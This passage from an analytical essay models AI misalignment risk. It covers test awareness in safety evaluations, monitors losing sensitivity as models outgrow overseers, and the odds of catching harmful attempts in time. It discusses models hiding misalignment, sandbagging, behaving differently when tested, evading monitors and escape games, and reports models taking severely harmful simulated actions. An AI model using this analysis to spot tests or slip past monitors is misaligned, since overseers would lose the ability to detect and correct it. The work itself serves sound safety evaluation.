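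On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall at recognising tests and 0.95 on agentic transcripts. On chat, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, while two human reviewers scored 0.81. The humans scored 0.996 on agentic transcripts, which suggests that those tests looked very artificial. These models are now old, so their scores are best treated as a starting point.

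None of the scores is a value of *a*. The method can overstate awareness because the question itself can alert a model to the test, which The Decoder reports sometimes happened. A model might therefore spot a test when asked but never think of it while working. The method can also understate awareness, because a model reading someone else's transcript can't probe its surroundings, while a model in the middle of a task can open a file or query a server to see whether the answer makes sense. A model that wants to hide its awareness could also misclassify transcripts on purpose.

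Needham and colleagues also found that the models guessed "test" too often. A misaligned model benefits from test awareness only if it can tell tests from real use. A model that takes everything for a test would behave well in both, at least until something convinced it otherwise. An assessor should therefore also check how often the model thinks it is in a test during real use. A high *a* is much less worrying if that figure is 80% in both settings than if it is 80% in tests and 5% in real use.

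### Suppressing awareness inside the model

The third method is to change whether the model recognises the test and observe how its behaviour changes. In Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content". These had grown stronger during training and became active in a scenario designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When researchers suppressed them, the model stated much less often that it was aware of being tested and, in some cases, misbehaved more. Transformer reports that it still behaved at least as well as previous Claude models. Awareness accounted for some, but not all, of the improvement in its test results.

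The change in behaviour gives an estimate of *a* if we are willing to make some assumptions. Let $r$ be the rate of misbehaviour in the ordinary test, $r_U$ the rate after suppression, and $r_A$ the rate when the model is fully aware. Since $r$ is a mixture of the other two,

$$a = \frac{r_U - r}{r_U - r_A}$$

Suppose misbehaviour rises from 3% to 10% when researchers suppress awareness (illustrative figures again). Then *a* is 0.7 if an aware model never misbehaves, and higher if it sometimes does, because the denominator is smaller.

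Researchers can suppress only the representations they have found. If the model has other ways to recognise a test, some awareness remains after suppression, so the 10% is too low and *a* is even higher. Altering a model's activations could also cause the opposite error, because it may directly damage the model's judgement or values, and the extra misbehaviour would then have little to do with awareness.

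OpenAI and Apollo Research tried a simpler intervention in a 2025 study of training against covert misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. When they removed remarks about tests from a model's reasoning, it took more covert actions, and when they added such remarks, it took fewer. The training had cut the rate of covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 but had also made the models reason about tests more explicitly. Some of the drop may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests. Deleting a remark doesn't necessarily remove the model's awareness that it is being tested, so this method, like counting remarks, can miss awareness that the model doesn't state.

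### Whose awareness goes into the formula

The *a* in the formula refers to the awareness of misaligned models, but nearly all the measurements come from models whose alignment is unknown. If most of those models are aligned, the measurements mostly describe aligned models.

I see no good reason to expect misaligned and aligned models to be equally aware of tests. A model with something to hide has more reason to look for signs of a test and less reason to mention any it finds, so it could recognise tests more often than an aligned model but say so less often. But a model that is misaligned because it is careless or too eager to finish the task might never consider whether it is being tested.

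Measuring test awareness in model organisms would help, but a model trained on examples of sabotage hasn't necessarily learned to check whether it is being watched. Anthropic's sabotage models, for example, had no training in evading the audit.

The awareness of aligned models still belongs in the calculation, because it affects the false alarm rate. If *b* is the chance that an aligned model recognises the test,

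$$f = (1-b)\,f_U + b\,f_A$$

where $f_U$ and $f_A$ are the false alarm rates for unaware and aware models. It would be natural to assume that awareness can only lower the false alarm rate, since an aligned model that knows it is in a test should have no trouble passing. Recent evidence from OpenAI contradicts this.

### When awareness makes a model look worse

On 3 November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI published a study of one safety test, which measures whether a model respects warnings. They compared the test with similar situations from real use, which they found in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

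All six models in the study did worse in the test than in real use, with success rates 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower, according to Infobae. Their output identified the situation as a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, so they could tell the two apart fairly well. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls the lower success rates in the test somewhat surprising, given the intuition that models behave better when they know they are being tested.

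Hsu and Arnesen's explanation is that the model's guess about the purpose of the test mattered more than noticing the test. The model succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where it guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those where it thought it was being tested for prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. Presumably, a model on guard against planted instructions will ignore a warning it comes across, which would be correct in a prompt injection test but was wrong in this one.

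Wrong guesses may not explain the whole gap. The overall success rate in the test was 46.1%. If the models had guessed correctly on every attempt and then succeeded 61.3% of the time, the rate would have risen by about 15 points, which wouldn't close the largest gap. A scenario with an obvious purpose may also be easier to pass for other reasons. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only approximately match test cases to real ones, and that six models are a small sample.

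Anthropic's attempts to recreate its worst incident have a related problem. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved this way about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. A model may be willing to do things in a simulation that it would refuse to do to real people, so the 30% may overstate how often the newer models would take such actions outside one. However, Mythos 5 made similar statements during the real incident, so an assessor can't ignore misbehaviour that follows them.

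Awareness can therefore bias an estimate of misbehaviour in either direction, so always adjusting the estimate upwards will sometimes make it less accurate. Awareness can also make a clean result almost uninformative. Suppose that aligned models recognise the test 80% of the time, and that misreading its purpose then raises their false alarm rate from 5% to 30%. Their overall false alarm rate is 25%. If awareness has also cut the check's sensitivity to 24%, the check flags aligned and misaligned models about equally often, and a clean result leaves the probability of misalignment at 10%.

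### A model with something to hide

Hsu and Arnesen's result doesn't show how a model hiding misalignment would score. Nothing suggests that their six models were trying to conceal a tendency to ignore warnings. They seem to have been trying to do what they thought the test required, and often guessing wrong. A model hiding misalignment would also try to do what the test required, but its aim would be to avoid detection, which gives it a strong reason to guess correctly.

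The difference between 61.3% and 22.8% is worrying from this point of view because it is consistent with models doing much better when they know what the evaluator is looking for. As models get better at guessing this, ordinary models may stop failing tests because they misread them, and the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found could shrink. A misaligned model with the same skill would also pass more often.

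The comparison with real use also works best for behaviour that leaves a record. A researcher can read a Codex log and see whether the model respected a warning. If a model sabotages code too subtly for anyone to notice, it will appear to behave well in both the test and real use.

OpenAI found that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test still seems useful for comparing models. I would rely on that ranking for ordinary failures, but Apollo's judgement of GPT-6 Astra is more relevant to a model that may be concealing something. Transformer quotes Apollo saying that, given the model's higher rates of awareness of being tested, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". METR had made a similar objection to Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6.

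### Discarding the runs that look aware

If evaluators discard the runs in which the model recognises the test, the remaining runs are no longer a fair sample for calculating the rate of misbehaviour. The scenarios that most tempt the model to misbehave are often the least realistic, so their runs are the most likely to be discarded.

In an illustrative test, a misaligned model faces 500 mild scenarios and 500 tempting ones. When it doesn't realise it is being tested, it misbehaves in 1% of the mild scenarios and 20% of the tempting ones. It recognises 20% of the mild scenarios and 90% of the tempting ones as tests, and it never misbehaves in those it recognises.

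| | Mild scenarios | Tempting scenarios | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Runs in which the model recognises the test | 100 | 450 | 550 |
| Runs left after discarding those | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Misbehaviour in the runs left | 4 (1%) | 10 (20%) | 14 (3.1%) |
| Misbehaviour if the model never recognised the test | 5 (1%) | 100 (20%) | 105 (10.5%) |

Keeping every run would give a rate of 1.4%. Discarding the aware runs raises it to 3.1%, still less than a third of the correct 10.5%.

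An assessor can correct this by calculating the rate separately for each kind of scenario, then averaging the rates, weighted by each kind's original share of the runs. Here that gives (1% + 20%)/2 = 10.5%. The correction works only if the assessor can identify every aware run. If the model states its awareness in half of the aware runs, the other 275 stay in the sample and lower the measured rate of misbehaviour, so the corrected estimate is only 2.3%.

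Whether a model recognises a test can also depend on what it was about to do. Suppose a model considers sabotage in 100 of 1,000 runs, and would go through with it each time if it didn't notice the test. Considering sabotage makes it check its surroundings more carefully, so it recognises the test in 90 of those 100 runs, but in only 300 of the other 900. Discarding the 390 runs where it recognised the test leaves 10 cases of sabotage in 610 runs, or 1.6%. If it had never recognised the test, the rate would have been 10%. Sorting the runs by scenario wouldn't correct this, because the difference in awareness came from the model's own plans.

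Where awareness of the test makes models fail, discarding those runs has the opposite effect and removes misbehaviour from the results. That may be right if the model failed only because it misread the test, but the assessor would have to establish this first.

Discarding runs also leaves less data. In Hsu and Arnesen's test, throwing out the runs in which the model stated that it was aware of being tested would have removed 57% to 84% of the results, depending on the model. METR (2026) had a similar problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete half the time. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several informative long tasks. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR didn't consider it a robust measurement.

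An assessor can be more open about the uncertainty by treating the discarded runs as missing data. In the example with 1,000 runs, the model recognised the test in 550 and misbehaved in 14 of the other 450. If it would have misbehaved in none of the 550 had it not recognised the test, the rate is 1.4%, and if it would have misbehaved in all of them, the rate is 56.4%. That range is too wide to be much use, but it shows how much the 3.1% from discarding those runs depends on assumptions about behaviour that nobody could observe. An assessor can narrow the range by arguing for particular assumptions, which a reviewer can then dispute.

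Automated auditors can introduce the same bias without anyone deciding to discard a run. An auditor might rewind a conversation when the model mentions a test, then try a different approach. If the assessor counts only the final version of each conversation, the results leave out the earlier attempts in which the model mentioned a test. The assessor should also report the results of all attempts.

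### Building tests from real work

The better remedy is to make tests that models don't recognise, which developers now do by starting from real work. OpenAI takes conversations from real use, removes identifying details, and asks a new model to continue from the same point. Agentic tasks are harder because the new model may run a command that the original model never ran. OpenAI uses a second language model to invent a plausible response to that command, based on a snapshot of the files and a record of the original session.

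*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in OpenAI's simulations as in real use, unlike in traditional tests. Equal rates are a sensible target because a misaligned model can't use its suspicions to tell a test from real use if they are equally strong in both. The simulations also predicted how often models would misbehave after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were more accurate than one simpler forecast in 8 of 11 cases and more accurate than another in all 4.

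OpenAI has also applied simulation to its largest models. In one simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, it found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers whether researchers and governments without access to a developer's private data could use public chat records instead.

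These results are encouraging for misbehaviour that developers can see. They are weaker evidence about hidden misalignment, because the real-use figure that the simulation predicts also counts only detected misbehaviour. If a model hid its misbehaviour both in the simulation and in real use, the forecast would still look accurate.

Developers are fairly open about the other limits. OpenAI warns that a simulated tool response can contradict something the model has already seen and so reveal that it is being tested. Environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so OpenAI says it must keep checking whether its results still predict real behaviour. Anthropic builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more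 capable*. But Anthropic concedes that its measures of test awareness are imperfect and that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

Making tests more realistic can also make them less sensitive, because ordinary work seldom gives a model a good opportunity to do something terrible. OpenAI acknowledges that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine use. Suppose that switching from tempting scenarios to real conversations cuts *a* from 0.8 to 0.1, but also cuts the sensitivity for unaware models from 80% to 30% because few conversations contain the right opportunity. If the sensitivity for aware models, $s_A$, stays at 10%, overall sensitivity rises only from 24% to 28%. The chance of misalignment after a clean result falls from 8.2% to 7.8%, which hardly justifies the effort.

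One way to address this is to build tests from past failures. OpenAI built adversarial tests from failures during internal use of a model designed for long tasks, and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Such tests give the model a real opportunity to misbehave in realistic surroundings. However, they cover only the kinds of failure that somebody has noticed, and Anthropic still regards building tests that represent a model's behaviour in deployment as an open research problem.

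## Detection rates that fall as the system outgrows its overseer

An overseer can miss a model's misbehavior in a test. How often this happens probably depends on the capability gap, the difference in ability between the model and the person or program overseeing it. The gap can change with each new model even if the developer keeps the same check, so last year's estimate of the check's sensitivity may be out of date.

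### Why the gap matters

Experiments on ordinary error checking suggest that a monitor's sensitivity depends on both the system's ability and the overseer's. Better monitors can therefore help, but a sensitivity figure measured on one system may not hold for a more capable one, even if the monitor stays the same. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check one another's answers to problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to detect, while strong models tended to build a consistent argument on an early mistake. Models that were better at solving the problems were also generally better at checking answers to them.

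These were honest mistakes, and a model trying to hide something could be harder to catch. But checking work is often easier than doing it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to difficult maths problems, and each judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had solved correctly. An overseer may therefore be able to check a system somewhat more capable than itself.

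### Four possible curves

A risk model needs a curve that gives the sensitivity at each gap in ability between system and overseer. The four curves below all start at the earlier example's 80% sensitivity. They express the gap in Elo points, a scale from chess on which every 400 points of lead multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. The numbers are illustrative.

The constant curve ignores the gap. On the logistic curve, every extra point reduces the odds of detection by the same factor:

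$$\frac{s}{1-s} = 4 \times 10^{-x/400}$$

Here *x* is how much the gap has grown since the developer measured a sensitivity of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The plateau curve is the same until *x* reaches 300, then stays level because the system is already hiding as well as the task allows. (A full version would have another plateau at the other end, where the system is too weak to hide anything.) The threshold curve stays at 80% until *x* passes 300, then drops to 5%, the false alarm rate.

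| Growth in the gap | Constant | Logistic | Logistic with a plateau | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 80% | 69% | 69% | 80% |
| 200 | 80% | 56% | 56% | 80% |
| 400 | 80% | 29% | 42% | 5% |
| 800 | 80% | 4% | 42% | 5% |

A developer who had tested gaps only up to 200 points couldn't tell the constant curve from the threshold curve, or the plain logistic from the logistic with a plateau. But at 400 points, with a 10% prior chance of misalignment and a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of misalignment after a clean result would be 2.3% on the constant curve, 7.7% on the plain logistic, 6.4% on the logistic with a plateau, and 10% past the threshold.

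Each curve could be right for some check. A constant rate might suit a tripwire, such as an alarm that goes off when anyone opens a particular file, provided the system doesn't learn to avoid it. A threshold might suit a monitor that reads the system's written plans, if the system suddenly became able to plan without writing anything down. Zhou and colleagues found several shapes within one set of experiments. As the checkers got better at solving problems themselves, their accuracy rose steadily on problems of medium difficulty but barely rose on hard ones. On easy problems, it rose much faster once the checker could solve about 90% of them.

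The plain logistic also gives too low a sensitivity at the bottom of the table. At 4%, it is below the false alarm rate, so a clean result would slightly increase the probability of misalignment. This could happen if misaligned models learned to look cleaner than aligned ones, but an extrapolated curve is not evidence that they have. Without such evidence, the modeller should keep the curve from falling below the false alarm rate.

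### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured curves of this kind by treating oversight as a game. An overseer, which they call the Guard, plays against a system that is trying to get past it, which they call Houdini. If their Elo ratings at the game are $E_G$ and $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

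Equal ratings give a probability of 50%. If the overseer is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. A 200-point deficit gives 24% and an 800-point deficit gives 1%.

These are ratings at one particular game, and a model's general ability may affect them a lot or hardly at all. As a measure of general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They assumed that skill at the game depends on general ability *g* in three stages:

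$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$ the model is too weak to play properly, and above $g_2$ it cannot improve any further, like a perfect tic-tac-toe player. Between the two, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game. If α were 0.5 for both sides and equally able players were evenly matched, a 400-point gap in general ability would become a 200-point gap in the game, and the overseer would win 24% of the time instead of 9%.

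To fit the curves, Engels and colleagues played every overseer against every system and recorded how often each side won. They then found the two ratings for each model, one as overseer and one as system, that best explained the results, and resampled the data 200 times to see how uncertain the ratings were. Finally, they fitted four shapes to the ratings: a straight line, a line with a plateau at the bottom, one with a plateau at the top, and one with both. They chose between these using the Akaike information criterion,

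$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln \hat{L}$$

where *k* is the number of parameters and $\hat{L}$ is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. Lower is better, so a plateau has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to justify its extra parameter. A simple counting game showed all three stages, with skill levelling off once models found the winning strategy.

On the sloping parts of the curves, let $m_G$ and $m_H$ be the slopes for the overseer and the system, *g* the overseer's general ability, and *d* the gap. The difference in their ratings at the game is then

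$$E_G - E_H = c + (m_G - m_H)\,g - m_H\,d$$

where *c* is a constant. The win rate depends on the gap alone only if the slopes are equal. If the system's slope is zero, the gap drops out and only the overseer's ability matters. If the system's slope is steeper than the overseer's, the overseer loses ground as both improve, even with the gap held steady.

### What happened in the four games

The slopes differed greatly between games. The table's last column gives the estimated success rate for nested oversight of a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

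| Game | What the system tries to do | System's skill as general ability rises | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Nested success at 400 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Avoid exposure as the killer among five villagers | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge that its side is right | Roughly flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful change in a program | Rises steeply | Nearly flat | 10.0% |
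| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Roughly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the target. Every step has to succeed, so the overall success rate is the product of the win rates at each step. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that maximized this product.

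Splitting the gap into steps doesn't always help. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the target is 400 points above the first overseer. If players of equal general ability are evenly matched, one step succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 points succeed 24% × 24%, or 6%. If the overseer instead has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps succeed 76% × 76%, or 58%. The 9.4% for Wargames is close to the 9% for one step between evenly matched players only by coincidence, because it depends on that game's slopes and starting advantage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier developer using oversight protocols like nested oversight in production.

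The difference between the games matters because an assessor has to decide which one a real check resembles. With the usual 10% prior and 5% false alarm rate, using these figures as sensitivities gives a 5.3% chance of misalignment after a clean result from Debate and 9.6% after one from Wargames.

Even that comparison makes Debate look better than it is, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time, and 51.7% is barely higher. If the judge is right 51.7% of the time whichever side is true, its sensitivity is 51.7% but its false alarm rate is 48.3%, so a clean result lowers a 10% prior only to 9.4%. In Backdoor Code, a sensitivity of 10% with no false alarms would lower it to 9.1%. But the scoring for Backdoor Code doesn't count false alarms, so the correct figure could be higher.

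The overseer in Backdoor Code can also win without detecting anything, because the system loses if it fails in all five of its attempts to write a working backdoor. More capable models won more often because they wrote more working backdoors, but they were no more likely to get a working backdoor past the overseer. The steep slope in this game therefore comes from competence at sabotage, and the detection rate for working backdoors should be roughly constant across systems. A risk model that used the overseer's win rate as a sensitivity and also counted the system's growing ability to cause harm would count the same change twice.

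Engels and colleagues tested 14 models between February and April 2025, with Arena ratings from 1103 (Llama 3.2 3B) to 1377 (ChatGPT-4o). The widest gap they could test was therefore 274 points, where the plain Elo formula gives the weaker side a 17% chance of winning. The figures for 400 points assume the fitted lines continue and neither side reaches a plateau. The systems were also following instructions to deceive, and in Wargames another model narrated the escape attempts and decided whether they had worked. A model may be much better or worse at describing an escape than at carrying one out.

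### Results from newer models

METR has looked for the same effect in more recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), an agent works on a software or research task while secretly carrying out a side task, such as installing a package with a known security flaw. A monitor reads the transcript and rates how likely it is that the agent is doing something besides the main task. For each pair of agent and monitor, METR set the flagging threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs.

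In METR's runs where the monitor couldn't see the agent's reasoning, agents completed the side task unnoticed more often when their time horizon was long compared with the monitor's. The ratio of the two time horizons works like a gap between agent and monitor, because it stays the same if both horizons double. But METR had only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and most agents made little effort to disguise what they were doing. The thresholds were also noisy, since even with 120 innocent runs, only about six determine where a 5% threshold falls.

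Detection also depended heavily on what the monitor could see. On average, monitors caught GPT-5 in 52% of the runs where it completed the side task, and in 80% when they could also read its reasoning. For Sonnet 4.5 the increase was smaller, from 72% to 78%, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning. On the logistic curve, a drop from 80% to 52% equals the effect of the gap growing by about 230 Elo points. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by OpenAI researchers, warns that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning may be fragile under different training methods or continued scaling. A developer's monitors could therefore become much less sensitive even if the gap stayed the same.

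*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) only partly supports the upward trend that Engels and colleagues found for judges. In the study, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar scientific topics. Reading the debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

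*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests one reason for mixed results. One model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, another copy of it criticised the answer, and a weaker model judged. Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage and the judge tended to repeat its claims without checking them. The judge's own ability didn't predict which pairings would benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but a capability gap can evidently benefit the overseer if the more capable model assists it.

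How much an overseer reasons may matter as well as its ability. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), AI supervisors watched other agents and intervened when they thought something was going wrong. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, tied for first place with Gemini 3.8 Flash. These two also reasoned the most, writing about 8,700 and 5,900 tokens per check respectively, compared with about 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The experiment tested ordinary failures, not concealment, and reasoning length may not have caused the difference. Still, a developer who judged the overseers by their general ratings would have expected a different ranking.

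### Monitors that overlook what they could have caught

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) presents the strongest evidence against blaming misses mainly on capability. Xu defines the oversight gap as the difference between a monitor's accuracy and the best accuracy possible with the information it has. In the experiment, an assistant serves several customers and tells one of them a personal detail, such as a delivery address. The monitor must decide whether the detail belongs to another customer.

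Sometimes no monitor could tell. If the leaked address looks just like a correct one, a single transcript contains no clue. Xu measures the available evidence by the total variation distance, TV, between clean and leaking transcripts, which runs from 0 when they look identical to 1 when they never overlap. For any set of transcripts, the probability that a leak produces one of them can exceed the probability that a clean session does by at most TV. The transcripts that a monitor flags are one such set, so

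$$s - f \le \text{TV}$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks flagged (*s*) and the share of clean sessions passed (1 − *f*), which equals (1 + *s* − *f*)/2. Because *s* − *f* can't exceed TV, balanced accuracy can't exceed (1 + TV)/2.

At TV = 0, nine models did no better than chance, which was the best possible result. At TV = 1, every leaked value was the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of an address. A 20-line program scored 100%, while the nine models averaged 60.9% and each fell short by 30 to 49 percentage points. Xu found no sign that more capable models had smaller shortfalls (rank correlation 0.15, *p* = 0.71).

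Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. Across seven of the models, average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to perfect accuracy. If we assume a 5% false alarm rate with and without the instruction, sensitivity rose from about 23% to 73%. On the logistic curve, an overseer would need about 380 more Elo points to get the same rise in sensitivity from ability alone.

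The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than the effect of the instruction. Xu cautions that nine models can reveal only a large effect, because a rank correlation would need to be about 0.7 to be significant at the usual 5% level. After seeing the instruction's effect, Xu also withdrew an earlier claim that the shortfall was independent of capability. About 16 points of the shortfall remained, and capability could explain some of that.

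Xu's results are also compatible with detection rates that fall as the gap between system and monitor grows. The experiment varied the monitor but not the system. A fixed procedure produced the leaks, so they didn't become subtler, as they might with a more capable system. The nine monitors ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind current models. A better instruction could raise detection rates across all gaps without changing how steeply they fall.

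Even a stronger overseer is limited by the evidence it sees. When a leak was invisible in a single transcript, telling models to imagine a second run with different data from other customers left their accuracy at 50.4%. Showing them a real second run, with a rule for comparing the two, raised it to 90.0%. Sandbagging may present the same problem, because a deliberately poor performance can look exactly like an honest one until someone sees what the model does under other conditions. Xu offers this as an analogy and didn't test it. If the analogy holds, the detection rate of an overseer with only one transcript would level off, and extra ability wouldn't raise it.

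### Using the curve in a forecast

Forecasting sensitivity requires projecting both the system's ability and the overseer's over time, because the same system could be overseen by a human reviewer, a small, cheap monitor or last year's best model. The measured gap between their abilities may also be smaller than the real one if the system underperformed on capability tests.

A risk model can easily leave vague how oversight will change over time. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe how automating research could strengthen or weaken it. Automation could free researchers to spend more time on oversight and give them better monitoring tools. It could also produce more work than they can review and leave them with less first-hand knowledge of the code. A company might also decide not to pay for oversight it could carry out. Chan and colleagues suggest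 tracking how researchers spend their time and how many faults get past human review, which would give forecasters some data on the oversight that actually takes place. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) also questions a safety argument that relied on human oversight. The reviewers thought this oversight would not stay stable over time, partly because commercial pressure favours less of it.

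Take the illustrative 80% check again, and suppose each new model gains 150 Elo points. The overseer improves too, but by only 50 points per model, so the gap grows by 100 each time. With the logistic curve and the same 10% prior for every model:

| Model | System's gain | Overseer's gain | Growth in the gap | Sensitivity | Chance of misalignment after a clean result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
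| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 150 | 50 | 100 | 69% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 300 | 100 | 200 | 56% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 450 | 150 | 300 | 42% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 600 | 200 | 400 | 29% | 7.7% |

A developer who kept using 80% would still report 2.3% for the fifth model. The table treats each model separately and leaves out misses that carry over from one to the next.

Now suppose the overseer also gains 150 points per model, perhaps because the developer always uses the previous model as the monitor and each generation improves by the same amount. The gap then stays constant, so sensitivity remains at 80% and the chance of misalignment after a clean result at 2.3%, even though the fifth model is as capable as in the earlier case. This works only if the developer can trust the stronger monitor.

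This result depends on general ability helping both sides equally. If each point of general ability adds a full point to the system's skill at hiding but only half a point to the overseer's skill at detection, 600 points of progress on both sides leave the overseer 300 points further behind at the task. Sensitivity then falls to 42%, even though the gap in general ability hasn't changed. In a task like Debate, where the system's skill stays flat, the same progress by the overseer would raise sensitivity to 96%. A forecast should therefore state how much it assumes general ability adds to each side's skill, as well as the two paths. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical model of runaway AI progress, gives capability and oversight separate growth equations. It describes the use of their ratio to measure whether oversight is adequate as a modelling assumption, not a theorem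 about alignment.

The last row of the table is also an extrapolation if the developer has tested only smaller gaps. A modeler can handle this by giving each plausible curve a weight. With equal weights on the four curves above (another illustrative choice), the average sensitivity at 400 points is 39%, and a clean result leaves a 6.7% chance of misalignment. That is lower than the logistic curve's 7.7%, but a quarter of the weight is on the constant-rate curve, which becomes harder to defend as the gap grows.

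Better still, the developer could measure the detection rate again on each new model, as Canale proposes. If the curve forecast a rate of 56% for the third model and the overseers catch 30 of 100 planted problems, the curve was too optimistic, at least for problems of that kind. The developer should then revise it before forecasting the rate for the fourth model.

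## From one monitored action to the chance of catching harm in time

A runtime monitor's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a harmful action that it checks. A risk model needs a different number, the probability that the developer stops a misaligned system before it does serious harm. This probability can be higher than the sensitivity, because the system may make many attempts and the monitor could catch any of them. It can also be much lower, because the attempts may go unmonitored and people may ignore an alert or respond too late.

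### The chain

Suppose a misaligned system makes *k* harmful attempts. Write *c* for coverage, the share of activity the monitor sees, and *s* for its sensitivity to a single attempt. Write *r* for the chance that someone acts on an alert and *t* for the chance that they act before the harm occurs. If the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of catching at least one in time is

$$P = 1 - (1 - c\,s\,r\,t)^k$$

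The four steps of Anthropic's August argument about its safeguards correspond to *k*, *c*, *s* and *r*. It has no separate step for *t* because Anthropic applies the argument only to harm that the company could still reverse.

To see how much the independence assumption matters, suppose that coverage is 10%, sensitivity is 50%, and someone always acts on an alert in time. (These figures are illustrative, as are those in later worked examples unless a source is named.) Each attempt then has a 5% chance of being caught, and if attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

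That is correct if the monitor reads a random 10% of all actions. But a developer might instead monitor some surfaces, such as a particular coding tool, and leave others alone. If the system makes all ten attempts on one surface, and there is a 10% chance that the monitor covers that surface, the formula becomes

$$P = c\,\left[1 - (1-s)^k\right]$$

which is about 10%. The monitor would almost certainly catch the system on a covered surface, and has no chance on any other.

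| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% coverage, drawn afresh for each attempt | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 10% coverage, all attempts on one surface | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Full coverage, independent detections | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| Full coverage, but the monitor either always or never recognises the method | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Repeated attempts raise the chance of a catch only through the parts of the chain that vary from one attempt to the next, and this applies to the human response too. Suppose coverage is full, *r* is 80% and *t* is 50%. If both vary independently between attempts, the chance of catching at least one of ten in time is 89%. If the 80% is instead the chance that anyone is reading alerts that week, the chance of a timely catch drops to 75%, and no number of attempts that week could raise it above 80%.

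### How many attempts the system makes

A modeller might estimate that misaligned systems make ten attempts on average and put *k* = 10 into the formula. This overstates the chance of detection if some systems make far fewer attempts. Suppose that half the systems make one attempt and half make 19, and that with full coverage each attempt has an independent 50% chance of being detected. The developer then catches half of the systems that make one attempt and nearly all of those that make 19, or 75% overall. If every system made ten attempts, the developer would catch 99.9%.

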